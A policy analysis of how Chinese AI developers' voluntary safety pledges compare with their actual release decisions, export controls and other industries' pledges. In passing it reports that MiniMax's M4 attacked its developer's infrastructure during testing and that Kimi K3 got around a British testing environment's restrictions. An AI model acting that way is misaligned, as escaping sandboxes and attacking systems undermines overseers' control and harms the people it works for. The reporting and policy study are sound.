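Foreign governments have given Chinese developers reasons to look careful. The British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly examined the cyber abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July 2026 with the weights due by 27 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave Moonshot and other developers reason to expect that the two governments would publish findings on any strong model they released. The United States was also threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms, according to Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*. Just Security's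 *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. If Washington made such tests a condition of access to the US market, a developer with a record of testing would have an advantage.

Better safety practice would answer only some of the foreign complaints, however. Another article in Just Security, which argues for restrictions, objects that Chinese models helped with investment frauds that comparable American models nearly always refused. But it also accuses Chinese developers of smuggling chips and copying American models, and objects to the Chinese military's use of their work. Zhipu could publish an excellent safety framework and still face the last three objections. Some customers may also care little about a developer's safety practice. Semafor quotes the China technology specialist Samm Sacks, who argues that safety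 depends on who owns and operates the server. A foreign company that accepts this will run the weights on its own machines and worry less about the developer.

There is little sign that investors have demanded caution. Zhipu's value rose steeply in the months after its January 2026 listing, although it had no safety framework. DeepSeek may be different. On 19 November, the financial outlet Yicai reported in a headline that 31 backers of a large funding round had been revealed, and DeepSeek's policy appeared two weeks later. New shareholders might well ask for written rules, but nobody has reported that these ones did, and the timing alone is weak evidence.

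A developer also has a selfish reason to worry about a model that attacks computers, because the model could attack the developer's own. MiniMax's M4 attacked the company's infrastructure during tests and training. But this risk mostly encourages a company to protect its servers, which it can do while still publishing the weights. The danger is greater for everyone else, and the company has a selfish reason to prevent that harm only if victims, customers or officials hold it responsible. A Lawfare article predicts that regulators will rein in very capable open models because hackers will use them in ways that embarrass the Communist Party.

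Open weights benefit both the companies and the state. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) explains official support for them as a response to a shortage of computing power. Leading Chinese AI founders estimate that this shortage leaves China about two years behind the United States. Publishing weights also gives domestic chipmakers a model to design for. A company that withholds its best model gives up some of these benefits and can lose its users to a rival within weeks.

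### Practice changed when models improved

If the pledges had been the main cause, companies should have changed soon after signing, and signers more than others. In September 2025, nine months after DeepSeek signed the AIIA Commitments, Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* relayed a report that the company had quietly assessed its models for frontier risks. The report came from unnamed sources, and DeepSeek did not publish the results. If the report is right, a signer was doing some of the pledged work well before officials gave it much attention, which is the best early evidence that the pledge had an effect.

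The evidence may be so thin because the authorities' caution leads companies to keep information about AI risks confidential, as experts consulted for the same report said. Some companies that were silent in 2025 may therefore have done safety work they didn't disclose. If so, the pledge was more effective than it looks, at least on testing, but political caution outweighed the promise to be transparent.

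DeepSeek released a document on how it filters training data, which warned of "hallucination" and abuse. Chow points out in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that the release came as Beijing was increasing its oversight of the industry. It is equally consistent with the AIIA promise to tell the public about risks and with pressure from regulators.

CAICT paid little attention to severe risks in 2025. The safety benchmark results it published that year covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, fewer topics than it had planned in 2024. A state-affiliated think tank, in a report summarised in late 2025 by AI Safety in China, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The think tank also found that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A signer that read these publications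 would have seen little urgency in writing thresholds for catastrophic risks, but some reason to look at its coding models.

In 2026 both the models and official attitudes changed. In February CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark, although the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these risks. Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July that AI should "always remain under human control". According to the archive of AI Safety in China, Concordia AI announced in August that the indices on its risk-monitoring platform had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 the same month. By mid-October ByteDance had a new safety department, although its cloud arm had promised in December 2024 to set up specialised safety teams.

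Capabilities and official attention rose together and are not independent causes, so their effects are hard to separate. An expert interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* (around May 2026) said Beijing's thinking had changed largely in response to the technology, and that the government had put AI safety on its agenda without settling on a position. On that account, better models worried officials and companies at roughly the same time.

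The companies' choice of restrictions also suggests that capabilities were the main trigger. Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax all acted on computer attacks or code-breaking, where their own tests had just shown large gains. Xi's speech and the frameworks emphasised loss of control at least as much, but none of the three companies gave it as the main reason for holding something back. Officials were also concerned about cyberattacks, so political pressure may have played a part, but a general wish to please Beijing would probably have led to broader restrictions.

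### Moonshot acted without a pledge

Moonshot is the most useful comparison because it builds frontier models but did not sign at Seoul and was not among the first seventeen AIIA signers. It could be one of the five companies that joined the AIIA list later, but no available account lists it.

On 24 October 2026 Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company had removed cyber-related data from the model's training material and practice tasks, while keeping general coding. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

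Moonshot noticed that the model steadily improved at finding and exploiting software flaws during training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced this to security content in its general data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Moonshot filtered both and tested the effect. In each test, the model received the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, along with a compiled copy and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had to gain the ability to run any code. A version trained without the filtering succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0 per cent for the version meant for release.

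Filtering thus doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but it could still do most of them. K3.1 Pro is still considerably better at this work than its predecessor. Filtering has one advantage over trained refusals, which is that nobody can recover the missing knowledge by removing a safeguard. However, someone with enough security data could restore it by training a copy of the model on that data. As Maier notes, the benchmark is also Moonshot's own, so outsiders cannot check the comparison with closed models that the company's case relies on.

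Even so, Moonshot did things that the Seoul signers had promised but not done. It announced a rule for open releases, tested a model for a severe misuse risk, and published the result before the weights. The rule depends on what others have released. Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro by saying that it remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. DeepSeek adopted a similar comparison in its policy about six weeks later.

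If a pledge didn't prompt Moonshot's decision, foreign scrutiny fits the dates better than draft export controls on some AI tools for attacking software. The government published the draft only a week before the launch, too late to explain the decision. Moonshot had to filter the data, train the model and compare it with an unfiltered version, which surely took longer than a week, though officials may have warned companies privately before the draft came out. The joint American and British test came in July, and in August Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British testing environment, which drew some publicity.

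Zhipu's example may also have influenced Moonshot. After Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 over cyber risks in August, a rival that released a strong model with no precautions would have looked careless. If the Seoul Commitments influenced Zhipu, they might have indirectly influenced Moonshot, which makes Moonshot an imperfect comparison. One company is also a very small sample. But Moonshot does show that a Chinese developer can take such precautions without having promised to.

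### Why DeepSeek has an ethics committee

DeepSeek's ethics committee, which must approve the weights of its more capable models, looks like a response to the law. Its name, "AI science and technology ethics committee" (人工智能科技伦理委员会), closely follows that of the April measures. The AIIA Commitments call for specialised teams and a leader responsible for safety, but not for an ethics committee.

DeepSeek's committee also matches China's 2023 rules on science ethics in size and structure, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The rules call for at least seven members, with a chair and vice-chairs. They also call for members from outside the organisation, but DeepSeek doesn't guarantee outsiders a seat, so it may have followed the rules only in part.

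Companies that are not frontier developers have also set up such committees. Soul, a social app popular with young people, was not one of the first seventeen AIIA signers. It announced an AI ethics and governance committee on 23 June 2026, less than three months after the measures appeared, according to 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会* (2026). New rules on AI companions, including a ban on virtual partners for children, were due to take effect on 15 July, which gave Soul a further legal reason. Both the measures and the companion rules are more likely causes than a pledge about AI safety.

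The April ethics measures probably explain why DeepSeek's committee exists, but not why DeepSeek chose to give it a say over open weights. They require review before a project goes ahead, but they don't require a company to compare a finished model with rival ones and ask its committee before publishing the weights. ChinaTechNews reports that, for its red lines, DeepSeek's policy refers to categories in the second version of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. That framework is not law, although Concordia AI belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety, which the laboratory's director leads.

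### How much credit do the pledges deserve?

A defender of the pledges could argue that their effects were bound to take time. A company cannot organise outside tests, staged access and a new release policy in a fortnight. It needs people who understand the risks and have the authority to raise them with management. The AIIA Commitments called for such people in December 2024, and CAICT asked companies for details of their teams three months later. When dangerous cyber abilities appeared in 2026, signers may have been able to respond quickly because they already had the staff. MiniMax, for example, had a head of AI safety who could explain what M4 had done.

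The pledges may also have given companies useful contacts and a way of thinking about the problem. Signers had a chance to compare safety practices with each other and with CAICT. More than two years before DeepSeek wrote down its own red lines, the Seoul text presented Chinese developers with thresholds and the idea of refusing to release a model. None of this would show in a count of published test results. Beijing may also have taken the subject more seriously because leading companies had already publicly accepted responsibility for it.

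Pledges can also prepare the way for rules. AIIA's earlier work on self-discipline fed into the regulation of recommendation algorithms. Rules on agents seem to have followed a similar sequence, but a scare over OpenClaw, an agent program that spread quickly in China, is a more direct explanation for them than the pledge. Thirteen companies signed AIIA commitments on agent safety in early February 2026, several government bodies then issued warnings about OpenClaw, and the CAC issued its joint guidelines on agents in May.

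The case against the pledges as the cause is simpler. No Chinese signer published a safety framework on time, which was the pledges' most specific requirement. Companies then began to change within a few months of each other, on the risk where capabilities had jumped. A company that had not signed the original pledges did much the same as those that had. Registration had already required companies to have testing staff since 2023. Concordia AI and CAICT were asking companies about frontier risks in March 2024, before Seoul, so those contacts did not depend on a signature either. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul text, although its policy comes closest to it.

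This second case is stronger on what triggered the changes. Without either pledge, Zhipu would probably still have hesitated over GLM-5.3, since Moonshot hesitated over a comparable model, and DeepSeek would probably still have an ethics committee. It is harder to say what the companies would have done once they were worried. They might have kept their tests private or filtered their models without explaining why, so the pledges may partly explain why companies give public reasons for a release. The best evidence for that would be internal records from 2025 showing that signers trained staff or drafted thresholds because of their pledges, but no company has published any.

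## What happened to other voluntary pledges when pressure came?

Voluntary pledges in China have lasted best when a ministry wanted the result and kept checking for it, though even then companies found ways to follow the wording without achieving the aim. Pledges that reduced companies' sales and lacked such backing failed quickly. American companies have also withdrawn promises that put them at a disadvantage against rivals, but they can openly refuse government demands, an option Chinese companies largely lack. Anthropic refused a demand from the US government in 2026, publicly and then in court, and suffered heavy consequences.

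| Pledge | Who asked for it | Who watched | What pressure came | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese internet companies' self-discipline, 2002 | An industry body close to the government | The government | Foreign criticism of Yahoo for signing | Binding censorship rules covering much the same ground |
| Chinese platforms' compliance letters, 2021 | The market regulator | The same regulator | The threat of severe punishment | The laws the companies had promised to obey |
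| Carmakers' pricing promise, 2023 | The carmakers' association, at the industry ministry's direction | The association and the press | A price war, then antimonopoly law | General promises about fair marketing |
| Carmakers' 60-day payment promise, 2025 | Nobody openly, but it followed a new regulation | The ministry, the association and suppliers | Fierce competition | Some improvement, then detailed rules |
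| Google's weapons and surveillance exclusions, 2018 | Its employees | Employees and the press | Competition and demand for defence work | General principles |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Nobody; the company offered it | Outside researchers and the press | Rivals that would not pause | A safety framework and public reports |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Nobody; the company set them | Nobody outside the military | An ultimatum from the Pentagon | The limits, but not the Pentagon's business |

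### Promises that Beijing wanted

The AIIA Commitments have a close precedent in the self-discipline pledge for internet companies that the Internet Society of China launched on 16 March 2002. Human Rights Watch (2002) described the society as government-affiliated. Signers promised not to spread information that might threaten state security or social stability, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *New regulations require Internet companies to censor news* (2002). AP's *China Internet Portals Sign Pact* reported more than 300 signatories within months. One was Tencent, which signed the AI pledge 22 years later. Tencent (2002) recorded that it signed the 2002 pledge with 20 other companies at an event organised by Guangdong province's communications authority.

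The pressure to abandon this pledge came from abroad. Human Rights Watch wrote to Yahoo's chief executive that by signing, the company threatened to undermine the internet's positive potential in China. Inside China, companies were under pressure to comply. New regulations that summer required internet companies to censor news, so a company that left the pledge would still have had to do much of what it had promised. According to CECC, a US commission that monitors China, Sina, Sohu, NetEase and dozens of other news sites signed another pledge in December 2003 to "voluntarily submit to government administration". The 2002 pledge lasted, but its strength is hard to judge because it was never tested without legal requirements behind it.

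The compliance pledges that Chinese internet companies made in 2021 were voluntary only in name. On 13 April, just after fining Alibaba a record $2.8 billion, the market regulator joined the cyberspace and tax agencies in summoning 34 large internet companies. Caixin (2021) reported that the companies had a month to stop breaking the law or face "severe punishment". According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the regulator also asked each company for a public pledge and posted the pledges on its website within the week.

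Baidu and ByteDance, which both later signed the AIIA Commitments, were among the first twelve companies to pledge compliance, according to CGTN's *China's Big Techs pledge compliance after Alibaba's anti-trust $2.8b fine* (2021). They promised to give up "pick one out of two", the practice of making merchants sell on a single platform. Most of the other promises were to obey existing laws on competition, consumers and data. If the companies behaved better afterwards, fear of a fine explains it at least as well as their pledges do. CAICT has no power to fine companies, so the signers of its AI pledge have much less to fear.

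### The carmakers' two-day truce

In 2023 the industry ministry, which also oversees CAICT, took a softer approach with carmakers. They had been in a price war since the start of the year, when several followed Tesla in cutting prices. On 6 July the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers gathered 16 carmakers, including Tesla and BYD, to sign a promise not to disrupt competition with "abnormal" prices. Digitimes reports that the association acted at the ministry's direction and that the promise was non-binding.

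Tesla introduced new referral incentives for buyers the next day, according to Reuters' *China's auto group retracts pledge to avoid 'abnormal pricing'* (2023). The programme was global, so Tesla had probably planned it before signing, but it still went ahead. A day later the association removed the pricing clause because it breached China's antimonopoly law. The carmakers' promises to keep the market orderly and avoid deceptive marketing remained, Yicai Global reported. By mid-August Tesla was cutting prices again, after its sales in China fell 31 per cent in a month, according to Fortune (2023).

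The law gave the association a reason to withdraw the clause, but the promise was already in trouble because a carmaker that kept its prices up would lose buyers to any rival that didn't. An AI company that withholds its weights while competitors publish theirs is in a similar position. The AI pledges are less likely to run into the legal problem, because each signer sets its own limits instead of agreeing on a common one with its rivals.

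### Sixty days, counted from when?

The same ministry and association had more success with a pledge on supplier payments. Competition had led carmakers to delay paying their suppliers. In June 2025, after the State Council, China's cabinet, had revised its regulation on payments to smaller firms, 17 carmakers promised to pay suppliers within 60 days (Li, 2026, *Carmakers deliver on 60-day payment pledge, finds CAAM*). The ministry publicly supported the promise almost immediately (Xinhua, 2025, *Chinese ministry backs carmakers' payment commitment to suppliers*).

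The association surveyed the 17 companies in February 2026 and found an average payment time of 54 days. But Gasgoo's *CAAM Releases Survey Report* adds that carmakers counted from different points. Some counted from delivery, others from when the invoice arrived or from when they had fitted a part in a vehicle and checked it. A few had used the promise to demand lower prices from suppliers in return for paying them sooner.

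The carmakers' accounts show slower payment. In the first half of 2026, 14 listed carmakers took an average of about 187 days to pay what they owed, 23 days longer than at the end of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China Pushes Automakers to Pay SME Suppliers Within 60 Days*. The association says financial reports can show longer periods because they cover different things, which may explain much of the gap between 54 days and 187. It doesn't explain why the average in the accounts rose while carmakers were supposedly paying faster, though slow sales early in the year may account for some of the rise.

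In September 2026, fifteen months after the promise, the ministry and the market regulator turned it into detailed rules. A ministry official told Xinhua that payment times had clearly improved, but that vague and slow inspections of delivered goods had let companies delay payment. Under the new notice, the payment period starts when goods pass inspection. Carmakers should inspect ordinary parts within three working days, and parts that need testing in a vehicle within five. They should generally pay in cash, and their contracts should not set a longer payment term than they publicly promised.

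Carmakers must also report to the ministry twice a year, an outside body will assess them annually and publish the results, and officials will make their own checks. Caixin's *China Tightens Rules to Speed Automakers’ Payments to Suppliers* (2026) reports that regulators also warned of heavier penalties. In November the ministry chose the carmakers' own association as the outside body. Yicai Global's *CAAM to Scrutinize Supplier Payment Practices at Major Chinese Carmakers* reports that the association will act as an "independent third-party organization", though that overstates its independence from the carmakers. CAICT would be similarly close to the AIIA signers if it assessed them.

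The carmakers' promise to pay suppliers within 60 days suggests that a ministry can get much of what it wants from a pledge if it keeps following up. But the carmakers still exploited loopholes for more than a year, and the ministry had advantages it would lack with AI safety. The promise set a specific deadline, and suppliers knew when they hadn't been paid. If an AI company skips a test for dangerous abilities, there may be nobody outside the company with a reason to complain, and a "realistic" risk baseline is much easier to interpret loosely than a payment deadline.

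Companies that signed the AIIA pledge describe their own practices, and nobody checks those descriptions. The payment promise was in roughly the same position before September 2026. If the ministry began asking for regular reports on risk baselines and publishing an assessment of each company, that would be good evidence that it wanted companies to keep the AI pledge.

### Google and Anthropic withdraw promises

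In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. The protests led Google to publish a set of AI principles, which nobody outside the company could enforce. The principles ruled out, among other things, building weapons, or building surveillance tools that violated international norms.

In February 2025 Google removed its list of things it would not build. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote in a company post that countries were competing for leadership in AI, and that companies and governments in democracies should work together, including on national security. Google kept general principles about human oversight, international law and human rights, which leave far more room than the list did to argue about whether a particular contract is acceptable.

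Without facing a comparable revolt, Anthropic committed in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if a model's abilities exceeded what the company's safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. It kept a safety framework and promised to publish its safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul Commitments, which include much the same promise to halt.

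No government had ordered either change. A Chinese developer whose rivals publish their weights could make Anthropic's argument at least as easily. If a company known for its concern about safety won't promise to stop alone, Zhipu or MiniMax would do little damage to their reputations by saying the same.

Chinese companies might not have to explain why they weakened their commitments. Google and Anthropic had published exact wording, so journalists could compare the old text with the new and ask why it had changed. Zhipu and MiniMax, which have no known thresholds, could loosen their internal standards without changing any public text. DeepSeek gave up some of that freedom when it published its policy in December 2026.

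### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

In the same month that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it kept a different promise even though doing so badly hurt the company. Its terms for the US military had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind.

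On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

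Hegseth had relied on two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin soon suspended the measures in her case, and on 27 August she struck most of them down. She found that the government had violated the constitution's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand.

In the Washington case, however, an appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) explains that the ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems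 and keep it out of defence work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

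The America First Policy Institute makes a serious argument in support of the Pentagon. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations", because it believes elected leaders should decide how the country fights. Lin answered that the department was free to choose another supplier, but not to punish this one across the whole economy.

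Anthropic needed a lot of money and outside support to resist. It told the court that the measures, if they took effect, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government offered no evidence against this. Retired military officers, 149 former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google supported the company in court. Anthropic also had something the government wanted. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, a senior defence official emailed to say the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Government agencies later worked with the company on its Mythos model.

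Even a complete victory would not let Anthropic enforce its limits, because it cannot see what the military asks Claude or change a model the military is already running. The limits exist only in the contract, so Anthropic could refuse to agree to a use but would have to trust the military to respect the refusal.

### What a Chinese company could do instead

None of the four Chinese cases includes a public refusal like Amodei's. In 2021, companies signed promises within days of the regulator's request. They had also recently seen what could happen after criticizing regulators. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, attacked financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Less than two weeks later, the authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, his payments company, which would have been the largest in history. The official reason was a change in regulation, but most executives must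 have noticed the timing. Ant has since signed the AIIA Commitments.

Going to court would be no easier. Chinese law allows companies to sue government agencies, but not over acts of state in fields such as national defence, and that exclusion would probably cover a dispute over military AI. China's constitution mentions free speech, but Chinese courts, unlike Lin, do not strike down government decisions on constitutional grounds. Her order cites a lawsuit in which Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, challenged a security designation, but that suit was against the American government in an American court. The court found procedural errors and left the designation in place.

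Many Chinese developers also have less to withhold because they publish their models' weights. Anthropic could refuse the US military because the military needed a contract to get Claude. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, including the Chinese military, and a licence clause would do little to stop a state that controls the courts. A developer could still refuse to adapt the model for a military customer or to hand over an unpublished one.

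Leading Chinese AI companies might have some of the same bargaining power as Anthropic. Only a few can build models near the frontier, and officials who need their engineers have a reason to keep those companies cooperative. A company could use that leverage to ask privately for more time or testing, which would be safer than refusing publicly.

The carmakers' behaviour suggests that companies may also agree to what officials want and then deliver it slowly or only on paper. An AI developer that disliked an order could blame a chip shortage or say that a model needed more work. But a company could use the same methods to escape its safety promises, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which it was doing.

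## How far does the state already direct these companies?

In early December 2026, most of the seventeen companies that had signed the pledges still chose for themselves what to build. The Chinese state controlled two of the seventeen and held small stakes in at least two more. It had more control over exports than over what the companies built. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting certain AI technologies, and the ministry treats publishing a model's weights as an export.

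### Guidance, approval and merger

The state can direct AI companies through guidance, approval or merger, in increasing order of control. Under guidance, the state funds companies, buys their products and tells them what it would like, but each company decides what to build and release. Under approval, each company still decides what to build, but officials can forbid its release. Under merger, the state combines the staff, computing power and models of several companies in its own project, which it may keep secret.

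The state can guide a company on one decision and require approval for another. Registration already lets officials block a public chatbot, but it does not cover downloadable weights, which matter most for severe risks. The test of approval here is therefore whether officials can stop a company from publishing its weights.

The state was guiding these companies long before they signed the pledges. From 2017 the science ministry named companies to a "national team" for AI and gave each a field to lead, such as self-driving cars for Baidu, medical imaging for Tencent and speech for iFlytek. Alibaba, SenseTime, Huawei, Megvii and 360 also joined, so eight of the seventeen signers have been on the team. They remained separately owned and kept competing, often in each other's fields.

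### Who pays for Zhipu?

Zhipu has closer ties to the state than most of the private signers. It came out of Tsinghua, a state university, and in March 2025 it took money from state-owned investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. A stock exchange filing, Zhipu's *于2026年6月22日举行之年度股东会投票表决结果* (2026), lists some of its shareholders. A fund that invests social security money held 1.5 per cent, a technology-transfer company with roots in Tsinghua held about 3.5 per cent, and co-founder Tang Jie personally held 6 per cent. The filing names only shareholders who had to abstain from one vote because they had an interest in it, so it may leave out other state investors.

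Stakes of this size do not give anyone control. But the state probably has more influence over Zhipu than its stakes suggest, because it also regulates the company, buys from it and decides whether it may sell shares in Shanghai.

Zhipu needs a great deal of outside money. Caijing's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026) reports that the company lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million. In 2026 it turned mainly to the stock market for funding. Its Hong Kong listing on 8 January, the first by a major Chinese AI developer according to CAISI, raised HK$4.3 billion (about $550 million). *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* (Cao, 2026) reports that in July it sought another HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion), enough to cover a loss the size of 2025's more than five times over. A company that can raise such sums from investors has less need to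 do what a state fund wants.

Zhipu's planned Shanghai listing would give officials somewhat more leverage over the company, because the securities regulator has to clear the share sale and could delay it if Zhipu displeased the government. Zhipu's executives will remember that officials halted Ant's share sale in 2020. Zhipu hopes to raise 15 billion yuan on the STAR Market, Shanghai's board for technology companies, and to spend 12 billion of it on its general-purpose models. Shareholders approved the plan in June. The new shares would make up between 2 and 8 per cent of the enlarged company, too few to give a buyer control.

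Government bodies and state-owned companies also buy Zhipu's models, often to run on their own servers. These contracts give the buyer a say over the system it has ordered, but not over whether Zhipu publishes the weights of its next model. The contracts are probably becoming a smaller part of Zhipu's business. Caijing puts the annualised revenue of Zhipu's API service, through which customers use its models over the internet, at about 1.7 billion yuan, more than twice the company's total revenue for 2025.

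In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu and several subsidiaries on its Entity List, saying Zhipu's research helped to modernise China's military. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them goods covered by American export rules, including advanced chips. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The department's notice described no particular military project, so the listing is better evidence of what American officials believed about Zhipu's ties to the state than of who directs the company. The listing may also have made Zhipu more dependent on the state, since a company that can't easily buy American chips relies more on domestic suppliers and on officials who can help it get a share of their output.

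### State-owned signers and shareholders

The central government controls China Mobile and China Telecom, and the Communist Party chooses the top executives of both groups. China Telecom's AI arm signed the AIIA pledge. Both groups run their own AI businesses, so for now they too are under guidance. But if the government told them to withhold a model or lend their engineers to a state project, no independent owner could object.

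Both groups have also bought into DeepSeek. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that China Mobile supplied about 7.7 per cent of the money in a 2026 round that gave investors 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. China Mobile's stake from that round is therefore about 1.3 per cent of the company. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors include some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions.

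### Talks about closing the best models

Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that Chinese officials had spent the previous month discussing limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced AI models, including some that companies had not yet released (Potkin, 2026, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*). The commerce ministry led the meetings, the state planning agency sent officials, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu attended.

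The limits discussed would have covered both open-weight and closed models. One source said officials had also talked about treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the national security law, and about restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups.

This account comes from three unnamed people. Two of them said that officials were still discussing the scope and that any limits might apply only to future models. It was unclear whether the limits would take effect. The government's orders so far have been narrower.

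| Date in 2026 | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| April | The state planning agency orders Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders | Decision |
| May | Legal experts suggest a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and no public or foreign release for the most sensitive models | Proposal, summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court |
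| Early June | Tighter control of overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data | Decision |
| June and July | Limits on foreign access to the best models | Talks, according to unnamed sources |
| 16 October | Companies must register before they export any technology on a new draft list | Decision, in force until the final list replaces it |
| 16 October | 23 AI technologies to join the list of banned and restricted exports | Draft, open for comment until 15 November |

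Zhipu had a lot to lose from the limits discussed in July, because it reaches foreign users largely by publishing its models' weights. Within days of the Reuters report, the press had reported the view of its founder, Tang Jie. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) describes an internal memo, seen by Bloomberg, in which Tang wrote that frontier AI should stay broadly accessible and not belong to a select few. He argued that real safety comes from wide participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers.

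This argument has some merit, since several of the most useful tests of Zhipu's models came from institutes that had downloaded them. But this kind of oversight starts only after release, and Zhipu itself later restricted access temporarily by delaying GLM-5.3's weights. Tang was also writing to his own employees, so the memo falls short of open opposition to the ministry his company had been meeting.

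Tang's plans for the company are better evidence of who directs it. *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump* (Jiang, 2026) reports that in a letter to staff on 11 July, probably the same document, he said Zhipu would spend the next two years on frontier research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) and would not pursue quick revenue from applications. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists four priorities: long tasks, autonomous agents, models that train themselves and "extreme safety governance". The week before, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, had said he would take no salary until MiniMax reached AGI. Neither account mentions an official setting these goals, and under guidance one would expect two founders to pursue the same goal separately.

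### The October export rules

The October draft restricted open models much less than the July talks had suggested it might. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) described it as the latest step in limiting transfers of technology that Beijing considers vital to national security. But the commerce ministry told Xinhua that most AI technology would remain free to export. Companies that publish technologies on the restricted list as open source would get automatic licences, which the ministry summed up as 即报即出, roughly "out as soon as reported". Technology that is already public would stay outside the rules.

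A company could also keep selling foreigners access to a restricted model through an API, an app or a website. It would need a licence to install the model on a customer's machines abroad, because the technology itself would then leave China.

The companies may have helped soften the draft. In answers that CCTV News published, the ministry said it had listened to the main companies' opinions beforehand, but it did not say what they had asked for. The government also had its own reasons for keeping Chinese models in use around the world.

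Even an almost automatic licence gives officials the decision over whether a company can publish its weights. Before October, the export rules did not require permission. Companies now have to apply, and officials can make approval slower or less automatic without a new law. The Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) makes the same point, that Beijing is not shutting off the outflow now but is making clear that it can.

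*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) relays the fullest explanation of which models the draft export controls would cover, given by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. A large model would be on the list if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), if it had more than 2 trillion parameters, or if its abilities were among the top ten in the world. The draft would also restrict any model trained on what the government classes as "important data", whatever its size. It would ban exports of models trained on "core data" and of agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure.

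By these figures, the rules would cover most Chinese frontier models. MiniMax's M4, with 2.7 trillion parameters, is over the size limit. GLM-5.3, with 753 billion, is well under it but might be covered because of its abilities. MiniMax gave safety reasons for delaying M4's weights in December, and the export rules may have had nothing to do with the delay. But from now on, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a delay comes from a company's own caution or from a ministry.

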